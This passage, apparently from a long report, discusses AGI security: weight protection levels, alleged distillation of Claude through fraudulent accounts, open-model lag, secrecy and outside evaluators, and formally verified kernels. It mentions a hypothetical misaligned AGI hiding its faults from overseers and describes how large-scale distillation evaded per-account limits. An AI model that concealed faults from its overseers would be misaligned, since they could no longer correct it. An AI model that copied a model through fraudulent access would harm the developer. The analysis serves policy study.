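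SL4 also takes advantage of the size of the weights. Suppose they fill two terabytes, and the hardware lets only one megabyte per second leave the data centre. A thief would need the whole connection for two million seconds, or about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The model's answers are much smaller. At six bytes per word, the same connection can carry more than 160,000 words per second. But a very popular service might need 50 times that speed, and then the thief would need only 11 hours. (These figures are invented, but RAND does put the size of frontier models in the terabytes.)

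Strong security gets in the way of business. Commercial models have to be online almost all the time, and RAND acknowledges that this limits how far a company can isolate them. At SL5, a developer might have to keep its best model on an isolated network and sell a weaker one. Its researchers would also work more slowly, because they couldn't freely download new programs or bring laptops into the room, and many routine experiments would need approval.

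Nobody can say exactly how much this would slow a company down, because the necessary standards are still being written. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 security controls, with the goal of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It focuses on buildings, hardware and staff, which companies have to plan years ahead. According to its abstract, standards should preserve as much productivity as possible. A developer that accepts the delay on its own may fall behind competitors that don't, and so lose the lead it wanted to protect. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, proposes a national sprint to reach SL5. Public funding could cover some of the expense, but researchers would still lose time waiting.

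### What developers have promised

In 2024, RAND found that developers' policies on dangerous capabilities lacked concrete security plans. The 2025 versions were more specific.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its security should stop most attackers, including criminal groups and ordinary insiders. It didn't claim to stop sophisticated insiders or governments that specifically target the company. This is close to RAND's SL3. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's levels directly, recommending SL2 for models that could significantly help people make weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could fully automate it. OpenAI's 2025 framework required stronger security for models it rated "High" or "Critical" but didn't tie these ratings to RAND's levels.

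None of the three promised SL5 in these documents, so none claimed that it could stop a determined superpower. The companies can revise these policies, so a promise from 2025 may not describe what a company does now.

It is harder to find out whether the companies keep their promises, because a detailed public description of their defences would help attackers. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, one expert on data-centre security said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still store weights on their laptops, though she expected companies to move the weights into data centres. A company that allows weights on laptops doesn't even meet SL2, which requires them to stay on servers. But she didn't name any companies, so her remark doesn't show whether a particular developer has broken its promise.

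Other dangerous industries don't rely on promises alone. RAND later studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors get companies to follow security standards, and identified four necessary elements: capable institutions with good leadership, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. The developers' policies provide requirements of a sort. An inspector with a security clearance could check compliance without publishing anything useful to thieves, but a government would still have to decide what happens to a company that fails.

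### Copying a model through its answers

Guarding a model's weights, even perfectly, doesn't prevent distillation, which requires only the model's outputs, and the developer supplies those to every customer. RAND counts distillation among its 38 ways to steal a model, but it is also a normal technique that companies use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) says people have argued for years over where standard practice in the AI industry ends and fraud begins.

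In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

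The requests targeted Claude's strongest abilities, such as programming and using software tools. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which is useful for reinforcement learning, and write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. A model trained on such reasoning can learn how to approach problems as well as the answers to them. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

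These figures also show why it is hard to stop distillation by limiting each customer. At SL3, RAND recommends capping the number of requests from one account. But 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is only about 670 per account, which a busy programmer might easily exceed. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across many accounts, such as thousands of similar requests about one narrow skill. It also shares information with other companies and checks some types of customer more carefully. It is trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers, but this is difficult because the clear explanations that customers want are also good training data.

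Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic also uses the accusation to argue for limits on chip exports to China. It already supported these limits, and they would hold back some of its competitors.

Even if the accusation is correct, nobody outside the accused companies knows how much the distillation helped. The question came up again when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. The White House claimed that Moonshot had built it by distilling Anthropic's Fable, but Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* notes that some AI experts were sceptical. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought that distillation clearly explained some of the model's improvement, but nowhere near all of it. Kimi K3 was the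 largest open model so far, with 2.8 trillion weights, and its size explained much of the improvement.

Distillation also seems to copy some abilities better than others. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn a known vulnerability into a complete attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, compared with 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. The American models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

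The institutes had turned off the American models' safeguards, which customers can't do. If the public service refuses to write exploits, anyone trying to copy the model has few exploits to learn from. This may be why Kimi K3 did so poorly, although Moonshot may have put less work into hacking. If the first explanation is right, safeguards on a closed model also make its dangerous abilities harder to copy. But a competitor can still develop those abilities independently, as Z.ai did when it let GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks.

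Anthropic warns that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It also says that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so restricting chips would limit copying as well as training. In the July post that opposed a ban on open models, the company added that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch. It didn't expect distillation to let China equal or overtake the United States, but thought it could bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones.

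### Keeping advanced AI away from terrorists

Guarding one company's weights isn't enough if an ability can spread through theft, copying and independent development. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose a broader plan modelled on efforts to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

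They treat superpowers and "rogue actors" differently. They expect superpowers to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that aims at dominance. Nonproliferation is for terrorists and small pariah states, which may not respond to such threats. It has three parts:

- Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and preventing smugglers from delivering them to rogue actors. Governments would monitor shipments and keep inventories, and the chips could report their own location.
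- Information security means protecting the weights of the most advanced models from theft.
- AI security, in their narrower use of the term, means safeguards that detect and block malicious requests, much as DNA manufacturers screen their orders.

Each measure covers a weakness in the others. Safeguards stop a terrorist who uses the ordinary service but not one who has stolen the weights. Someone with stolen weights still needs enough chips to run the model, and someone with chips but no weights has to train a model first.

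Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium, which governments controlled because nuclear weapons depended on it. The main objection is that advanced AI will spread anyway, because AI is much easier to copy than a bomb. Once one developer publishes a capable model, terrorists can download it instead of stealing one. Semafor's columnist argues that trying to enforce a ban on open models would be futile, and that people should prepare for a world in which anyone can download a powerful model without safeguards. He is writing about Chinese open models, not *Superintelligence Strategy*, but his argument applies to any plan that depends on keeping such models from spreading.

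Controlling chips also becomes less useful over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier models' performance within a year. Governments may be able to track the large clusters companies use for training, but not every gaming computer.

Discoveries about how to build better models are even harder to contain than weights. They are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, rather than stored in one file that a company can lock away. An employee can sometimes give one away in a short conversation, and a researcher who moves to another company takes much of this knowledge along, even without breaking any rules. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to obtain such discoveries and proposes five further security levels for protecting them.

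These objections are strong against a plan to keep an ability from terrorists forever, but weaker against a plan to delay them. Delay also gives countries time for the preparation that Semafor's columnist wants. A country that needs two years to improve its pandemic defences benefits if dangerous biology models spread two years later than they otherwise would.

But even a delay depends on international cooperation, because American security measures can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that all nations have an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons, because they would threaten China too. This is plausible for biology, where a pandemic could reach any country, but less so for hacking, since a government may tolerate a tool that mostly hurts its rivals.

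### How long does protecting the weights delay others?

The value of protecting a model's weights depends partly on how soon others can download an equally capable model. Epoch AI estimated this delay in May 2026 with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

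"Not clearly better" is a generous test. Scores on the index are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these samples. When they required its actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

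Now suppose a thief steals a new closed model and publishes its weights. If *L* is the lag of open models and *s* is the time between the model's release and the theft, both in months, then perfect security delays unrestricted access to that level of ability by

delay = *L* − *s*, or zero if *s* is greater than *L*

If an equally capable open model becomes available four months after a model's release, preventing a theft on the day of release gains four months. Preventing one three months later gains only one month, and after half a year it gains nothing because the open model is already out. The twelve-month lag in the table is an invented figure for a world in which restrictions on chips and distillation have slowed other developers.

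| Lag of open models | Theft on the day of release | Theft after three months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months gained | 1 month gained |
| 6 months | 6 months gained | 3 months gained |
| 12 months | 12 months gained | 9 months gained |

Restrictions on chips and distillation therefore make weight security more valuable, because they lengthen the lead that a theft could end. Weight security also makes the restrictions more valuable. If a thief can publish the weights on the first day, it matters little to the public that other developers would have needed a year to catch up. A government that spends heavily on chip controls could lose most of the benefit in one theft if developers protect their weights poorly.

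The calculation depends on several assumptions, but not much on whether the thief publishes the weights. A criminal group that keeps them to itself gains the same four months, because after that it could download an equivalent model.

One is that the index measures the abilities that matter. Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones, and the index leaves out unreleased closed models. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month gap would then be nearly eight months, though some of the difference may come from companies that run the open models badly for the testers. The blogger thezvi estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind,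 and probably six.

The lag also differs between fields. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, based on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as a closed model that was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. In October, Epoch AI put the lag for GLM-5.3 at six to seven months on its own cyber index. These figures are more useful than the general average for a company worried mainly about hackers.

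Another assumption is that the lag will stay about the same. AISI found that the lag in cyber tasks had narrowed since 2025, but Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag had grown from three months to four. AISI also warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large improvements seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Developers may also change what they publish. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it plans to release. If other developers did the same, and users couldn't easily train the abilities back in, open models would fall further behind in hacking than in other fields.

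The formula also measures time from the closed model's release, but a thief may take the model before then. Suppose the company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, and a thief takes it on the first day. Then *s* is −3, and perfect security gains seven months instead of four. A company may use its most capable models internally for a long time before releasing them, especially if it is worried about releasing them.

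AISI describes the lag as time in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. Four months is enough to patch a lot of software, but not to build vaccine factories. Each new closed model gives defenders only about another four months, so a hospital that always installs updates a year late will be unprepared every time.

When the lag ends, the open model may also be cheaper for attackers. In AISI's network test, one run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was less capable, but at that price an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

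For AGI, the most doubtful assumption is that a stolen model stops being an advantage once an equal one is public. If the model is very good at AI research, a thief could use those four months to build a better model, then use that one to build the next, and might stay ahead of the public for much longer than four months. Protecting the weights would then matter much more, and the developer would need SL4 or SL5 before it finished training the model, because a state would have a strong reason to steal it on the first day.

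## Can a tightly secured AGI project be held to account?

A developer that wants to stop a superpower from stealing its model has to keep most people away from the model, including many who could have checked whether it was safe. In principle, the developer can secure the weights and still tell the public what its models can do and why it considers them safe. But it can also cite security as a reason to withhold almost anything embarrassing.

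### When only a few people can check

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that the first AGI will stay secret for some months. He guessed that companies already had new capabilities about three to nine months before announcing them. The leaders of an AGI project would have reason to wait longer, for fear of a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. In the meantime, they could use the system to build more powerful ones.

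Kokotajlo expects that only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the newest systems are trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman AGI that the people in charge believe is aligned. People can notice and fix many faults, but a system with the wrong goals may try to stop them from noticing. If it is more capable than they are and already has access to everything, one such fault could be catastrophic. Outside reviewers might miss it too, but they would have less reason to want the system to be judged safe.

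Even if the AGI is aligned, the small group would have unprecedented power, and its members could abuse it without being villains. Kokotajlo imagines leaders who fear a trial for reckless decisions they made and ask their AIs how to avoid one. He expects such leaders to bring in the president early, because the president would then see a whistleblower as a traitor. He cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent. It was kept secret from Congress, partly for fear that it would lose its funding, but Soviet spies found out about it anyway.

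Some evidence suggests that the public already sees only part of what companies have. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) spent 11 weeks in 2026 reviewing Anthropic's internal data. It described three unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because it included the newer unreleased models. The public is months behind, and Anthropic invited METR to look, so this is much milder than the secrecy Kokotajlo fears.

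### A government project with its own checks

One response is to accept the secrecy and build strong checks into the project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how this might work if the US government merged AGI development into one project under its direct control, but takes no position on whether it should. The government might use the Defense Production Act to direct computing power to its project, which would effectively ban large training runs elsewhere. People dispute whether it could do this without Congress or the courts.

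The first argument for centralising is that companies may need the government's help to keep out foreign spies. A single project could also pause without being overtaken by an American competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting both technical staff and leaders trigger an emergency pause. At each checkpoint, the project would have to present a safety case, meaning an evidence-based argument that the next step is safe, before continuing. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or reject new training runs and any expansion of a model's permissions.

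Staff would have to report their models' abilities at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind the models grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list. The threshold for reporting an ability would be well below the threshold for a pause, to give leaders time to react. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American alert system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Employees could also raise objections anonymously through a representative, and these objections would have to be resolved.

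These measures would get a warning to the leaders quickly, but they help less if the leaders are the problem. Reports of dangerous abilities would go to the board, selected officials in the executive branch, and the project's own audit and risk-monitoring teams. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the officials are already on the leaders' side. Centralisation would also make outside scrutiny harder. Independent scientists would probably need a security clearance to test the models, and there would be no rival American laboratory to notice a mistake or hire an employee who had complained.

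The best protection is the board, because its authority would come from Congress. But Congress can only defend the board's independence if it knows what the project is doing, and the Manhattan Project's leaders hid their work from Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse would also strengthen whistleblower protections to cover any employee who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. She lists an internal power grab among the emergencies the project should plan for, and warns that a careless project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

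The freedom to pause is also less certain than it looks. The government would probably create such a project to reach AGI before its adversaries. Hastings-Woodhouse wants leaders to remain willing to give up that goal if the evidence shows they can't reach it safely, but that would be hard for people hired to reach AGI first.

### What a project can open without publishing its weights

Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad for humanity, for much the same reason as Bostrom and Alexander. He expected it to make the race closer, so that someone careless or power-hungry would win. He now thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, so an announcement would hardly speed them up. He also expects the Chinese government to find out about an American AGI whether or not the American public does. And he no longer trusts the plan to have good people build AGI first, because he thinks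 even they would be tempted to abuse so much power.

He also says he had thought about openness too simply. A project can open four things separately:

| What the project opens | What outsiders can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Run, study and change the model in private | Nobody can recall the model or monitor its users |
| Safety methods | Use the methods and improve them | Some methods also make models more capable |
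| Knowledge of what the newest systems can do | Prepare for new abilities and notice a sudden leap | Rivals and criminals learn what is possible |
| Decisions about those systems | Criticise the safety case and the people who approved it | Decisions take longer, and critics may see confidential details |

A developer can open one of these without opening the others. Z.ai, for example, published the weights of GLM-5.3 but not the results of the safety tests done before the release.

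Kokotajlo now favours a compromise that keeps the weights away from terrorists but opens much of the rest. Companies would publish the test scores of their best internal models and maintain an up-to-date public safety case, which employees could criticise publicly without permission. At least ten thousand outside researchers could use the internal models through a closely monitored service. He guesses that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the models and the safety cases. He is less confident about these policies than about the dangers of secrecy.

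Researchers' access is the hardest part to reconcile with security. The service would not reveal the weights, but someone could use it to distill the model, and Anthropic's experience with 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggests that this is difficult to detect. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but he thinks project leaders will exaggerate the harm, since their main foreign rivals will be spying on them anyway.

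One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay objects that disclosure wouldn't spread power. The commenter argues that whoever chooses the goals of a superhuman AI has all the power, that the president could take over the project if its developers told the world about it, and that there is no reliable procedure for turning the wishes of all humanity into goals for an AI. This is a serious objection to the hope that transparency would make AGI democratic. It is a much weaker objection to the argument for outside checks, because a scientist can find a flaw in a safety case whoever ends up in charge.

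### Publishing safety methods and hiding capabilities

Bostrom favoured openness about safety techniques, and *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes that governments adopt it as policy. They would publish the code, training procedures and tests they use for alignment (giving an AI the intended goals) but keep secret whatever makes their AI powerful.

Suppose the United States finds a better way to detect deceptive answers. If it keeps the method secret, its adversaries will continue to use less safe ones, and a loss of control in another country could still harm Americans. Publishing the method would make everyone's AI safer and preserve the US lead, because the method doesn't help anyone train a larger model. The essay concludes that publication has no strategic downside.

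An obvious objection to publishing safety research is that it often makes AI more capable too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, makes a model both safer and more useful. The essay accepts this, but argues that some safety research adds less capability than other research. It says governments should publish monitoring tools and tests, which add little. For methods that improve both safety and capability, they should remove the details that help with capability, and accept a small downside where that is impossible. This position is reasonable, but it contradicts the claim that publication has no downside.

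Publishing alignment methods may also give up a bigger strategic advantage than the essay acknowledges. A government that can trust its AI will give it more important work, including military work, so even a pure control method could be an advantage over a rival. That gives states a reason to keep such methods secret. The essay concedes that security agencies won't publish them voluntarily and proposes that legislatures force them to, with an independent authority deciding what counts as an alignment method and international inspectors checking compliance.

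Inspectors would need to look inside projects even if every state published its methods, because publishing a method doesn't prove that a project uses it.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, both companies signed the voluntary White House accord, which includes a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

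Earlier reviews had shown what outsiders can contribute. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence and overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. By November, METR thought such a speedup had happened and that the pace of research had doubled, probably mostly because of AI, which researchers used mainly as an assistant.

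But companies could control what evaluators published. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies also sought significant control over publication while negotiating the new arrangements.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these publicly without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. SecureBio,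 a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access is nothing like an employee's:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
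- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A broader assessment of its monitoring depends on further agreement.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

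None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI employees may also hesitate to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

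Redactions can leave the public with a conclusion but little of the evidence. Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk in a November report on the pace of the company's progress, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Outsiders can't judge the danger without knowing what is speeding up the research, but competitors can use that knowledge to speed up too. Withholding it also suits Anthropic commercially. In METR's separate pilot with four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), redactions had hidden nothing important to the conclusions apart from exceptions that METR pointed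 out.

Readers therefore have to trust the evaluator, so its independence matters. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although the companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. It pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

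Each evaluator is also another possible source of leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. Its list of updates on 23 November included new reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, but METR did not identify any of them as the embedded team's work.

The terms reported so far cover what evaluators can see and publish, but don't give them the power to stop a training run or a release. After METR's November report, its researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra can publish that judgment, but Anthropic decides how to respond. The company compares its evaluators to the inspectors that regulators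 place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Those inspectors work for an authority that can order a bank to change, whereas METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation.

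## Would more secure computers protect the world from AGI?

Outside evaluators can monitor Anthropic or OpenAI, but not an AGI that a stranger builds and sets loose. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson and colleagues, 2017) considers such systems. It predicts that the only limits on an AGI at large will be the rules that other computers enforce, such as a bank's requirement for the right credentials before it makes a payment. It therefore concludes that the world can't be safe against AGI until it is safe against cyberattack.

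AGIs will be able to do everything today's hackers do and much more, so stopping them requires at least being able to stop hackers. That might not be enough, which is one reason the paper also proposes having many AGIs that keep one another in check.

The first proposal rests on the hope that formal security would hold regardless of the attacker's intelligence. A more intelligent attacker is better at finding mistakes in a program, but can't find one in a program that has none. Peterson and colleagues think people could build formally secure systems well before AGI, because the work doesn't require advanced AI.

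### One file instead of the whole disk

Suppose you download a program that shrinks photographs and use it on one picture. On an ordinary desktop computer, the program usually runs with all your permissions, so it could also read your letters and send them to a stranger. Even a program without malicious code is a risk if it has a flaw, because an attacker could take control of it by sending you a photograph that exploits the flaw.

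Under capability-based security, the program starts with access to nothing. When you choose a picture, the system gives the program a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies that file and grants permission to use it. The program has no token for your letters, so it can't open them. It has none for the network either, so an attacker who takes control of it gets only that picture and can't send it anywhere.

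The same idea works for larger systems. Shimizu (2026), in *日本企業がサーバーに侵入されまくっている現状を鑑み、「絶対無敵を目指すOS」を作ってみた*, describes QEDOS, a small operating system he set out to build with AI's help. It receives encrypted web traffic and passes it to a company's internal servers, and it has five separate compartments. The compartment that decrypts traffic holds the secret key but can't connect freely to the servers, and the one that connects to them can't read the key. An attacker who takes over a third compartment, which interprets web requests, gets neither the key nor free access to the servers.

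### What the seL4 proof establishes

Capabilities are useful only if the kernel enforces them, since a flaw in the kernel could let a program take access that nobody gave it. QEDOS runs on seL4, the kernel that Peterson and colleagues consider the best example of secure software.

Tests can find errors in a kernel but can't show that none are left. The seL4 developers therefore wrote an exact specification of what their kernel should do and proved that its C code does this and nothing more. A computer checked the proof. According to the seL4 project, further proofs for some versions show that the machine code matches the C code, and that programs can't change or learn each other's data without permission.

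The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the about 10,000 lines of verified code since the developers completed the main proof in 2009. Over the same period, people found errors in the parts and versions of seL4 that the proofs don't cover. This is the project's own account, but the comparison is persuasive because it involves the same kernel, and even the unverified versions have fewer defects than normal software.

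seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists several assumptions behind the proofs. About 340 lines of low-level code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code have to be correct. The hardware has to work as the developers describe it, and devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof of confidentiality also leaves out timing channels, through which a program can learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes. People also have to set the system up properly. If an administrator gives two programs access to each other's data, the kernel will allow it.

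These assumptions weaken the claim that the attacker's intelligence doesn't matter. Intelligence doesn't help with attacks that the proof rules out, but a more intelligent attacker is better at finding places where the real machine differs from the proof's description of it. There are still far fewer places to look than in Linux, which runs much of the internet. The Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines of code, about 4,000 times as many as seL4's verified part.

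Peterson and colleagues worry most about hardware that a manufacturer or intelligence agency has sabotaged. They suggest running an open processor design on reprogrammable chips and arranging it differently on each one, so a saboteur can't know where to put a trapdoor. But this would make computers at least ten times slower, and they estimate that even a 3 per cent slowdown puts most people off a security measure.

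A secure kernel also doesn't make the programs running on it correct. If a bank's payment program contains the wrong rule, it will still pay the wrong people when it runs on seL4.

### Why secure designs are rare

Most of the necessary techniques have existed since the 1960s and 1970s. Peterson and colleagues blame their slow adoption on companies' incentives and on the trillions of dollars' worth of software already built on insecure foundations.

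Hackers mostly attack large targets, so a new company gains more from finishing its product than from making it secure. It also saves on training by using the same methods as everyone else. By the time the company is large enough to attract serious attacks, it has enough money to deal with them without fixing the underlying problem. Even a disaster might not change this. After a major breach, companies tend to put even more effort into the usual methods, because these count as best practice and an emergency seems a bad time to experiment.

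Peterson and colleagues therefore want to grow secure systems inside the existing ones. They call this a genetic takeover, a term from biology. Personal computers spread in a similar way, first complementing mainframes and later displacing them. Building codes also take a gradual approach, often requiring owners to reinforce a building against earthquakes when they renovate it rather than demolish it at once.

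One way to do this is to run Linux as a guest on top of seL4. A company could keep its existing programs and gradually move the most sensitive ones into separate compartments. An attacker who took over Linux would then control the guest but not the rest of the machine. The authors most urgently recommend upgrading the software of the American electricity grid in this way, because an attack could leave several states without power for months. They are also hopeful about networks run on distributed ledgers, where insecure programs quickly lose funds to thieves.

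In 2017, none of the listed secure systems was widely used. The plan avoids the cost of replacing everything at once, but it could take decades, as building codes do to make a city safe, and AGI may arrive sooner.

### How the 2017 forecast turned out

Peterson and colleagues predicted that, before AGI, software would learn to find previously unknown vulnerabilities and exploit them while in contact with its target. They didn't think existing systems would survive this.

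The first part has largely come true. Anthropic reports that many of the flaws its Mythos Preview model found were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos Preview also combined four flaws into an attack that escaped both a web browser's protective sandbox and the operating system's. Companies often layer defences like these in case one fails.

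Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes a larger search that OpenAI ran in October 2026. AI agents first picked out the 7 per cent of the Linux kernel that matters for security and that ordinary users' programs can reach. Other agents found 2,308 possible flaws in it within 12 hours, and a third group reproduced 1,724 of them. The agents then turned 948 distinct flaws into working attacks, each of which gives an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The search cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws.

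An attacker must already be able to run a program on the computer to use any of these attacks, so they aren't enough to break in from outside. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had exploited a different flaw from the assigned one.

The break-in at Hugging Face and GPT-6 Astra's results in Irregular's simulations suggest that AI can also attack live targets. AISI found that open models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so criminals may soon be able to run similar software privately. No AI yet meets Peterson and colleagues' demanding definition of AGI, so they were right that AI capable of such attacks would come before AGI.

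Existing systems have survived so far, partly because developers have used these abilities to repair software. Mozilla has fixed 81 serious flaws that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the security company found hundreds of bugs and submitted 64 proposed changes to open-source programs in the first week of a joint project with OpenAI.

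Finding flaws is now much faster than fixing them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that discovery alone doesn't protect users, and that volunteers who maintain software have to sort through more reports in the same limited time. Ten days after the Linux search began, 61 of the 948 flaws had a fix in the main version of the kernel and 43 had a provisional one. Another 299 were under public discussion, where attackers could read about them.

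In November Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote that fixes were now coming in faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". If this continues, repairing old software may work better than Peterson and colleagues expected. But nobody can tell when the repairs are finished, which is still a good reason to prefer a proof. People had examined OpenBSD for 27 years without noticing the flaw that Mythos Preview found, and an AGI might find others that Mythos Preview missed.

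### Can AI make secure software cheap?

Proofs used to take too long for most software. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had helped prove the security of the core cryptographic code of Signal, the messaging app, in four weeks. The researchers compare this with twenty years for seL4 and six for CompCert, a C compiler, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. (The twenty years must include later extensions, because the main seL4 proof was complete in 2009.)

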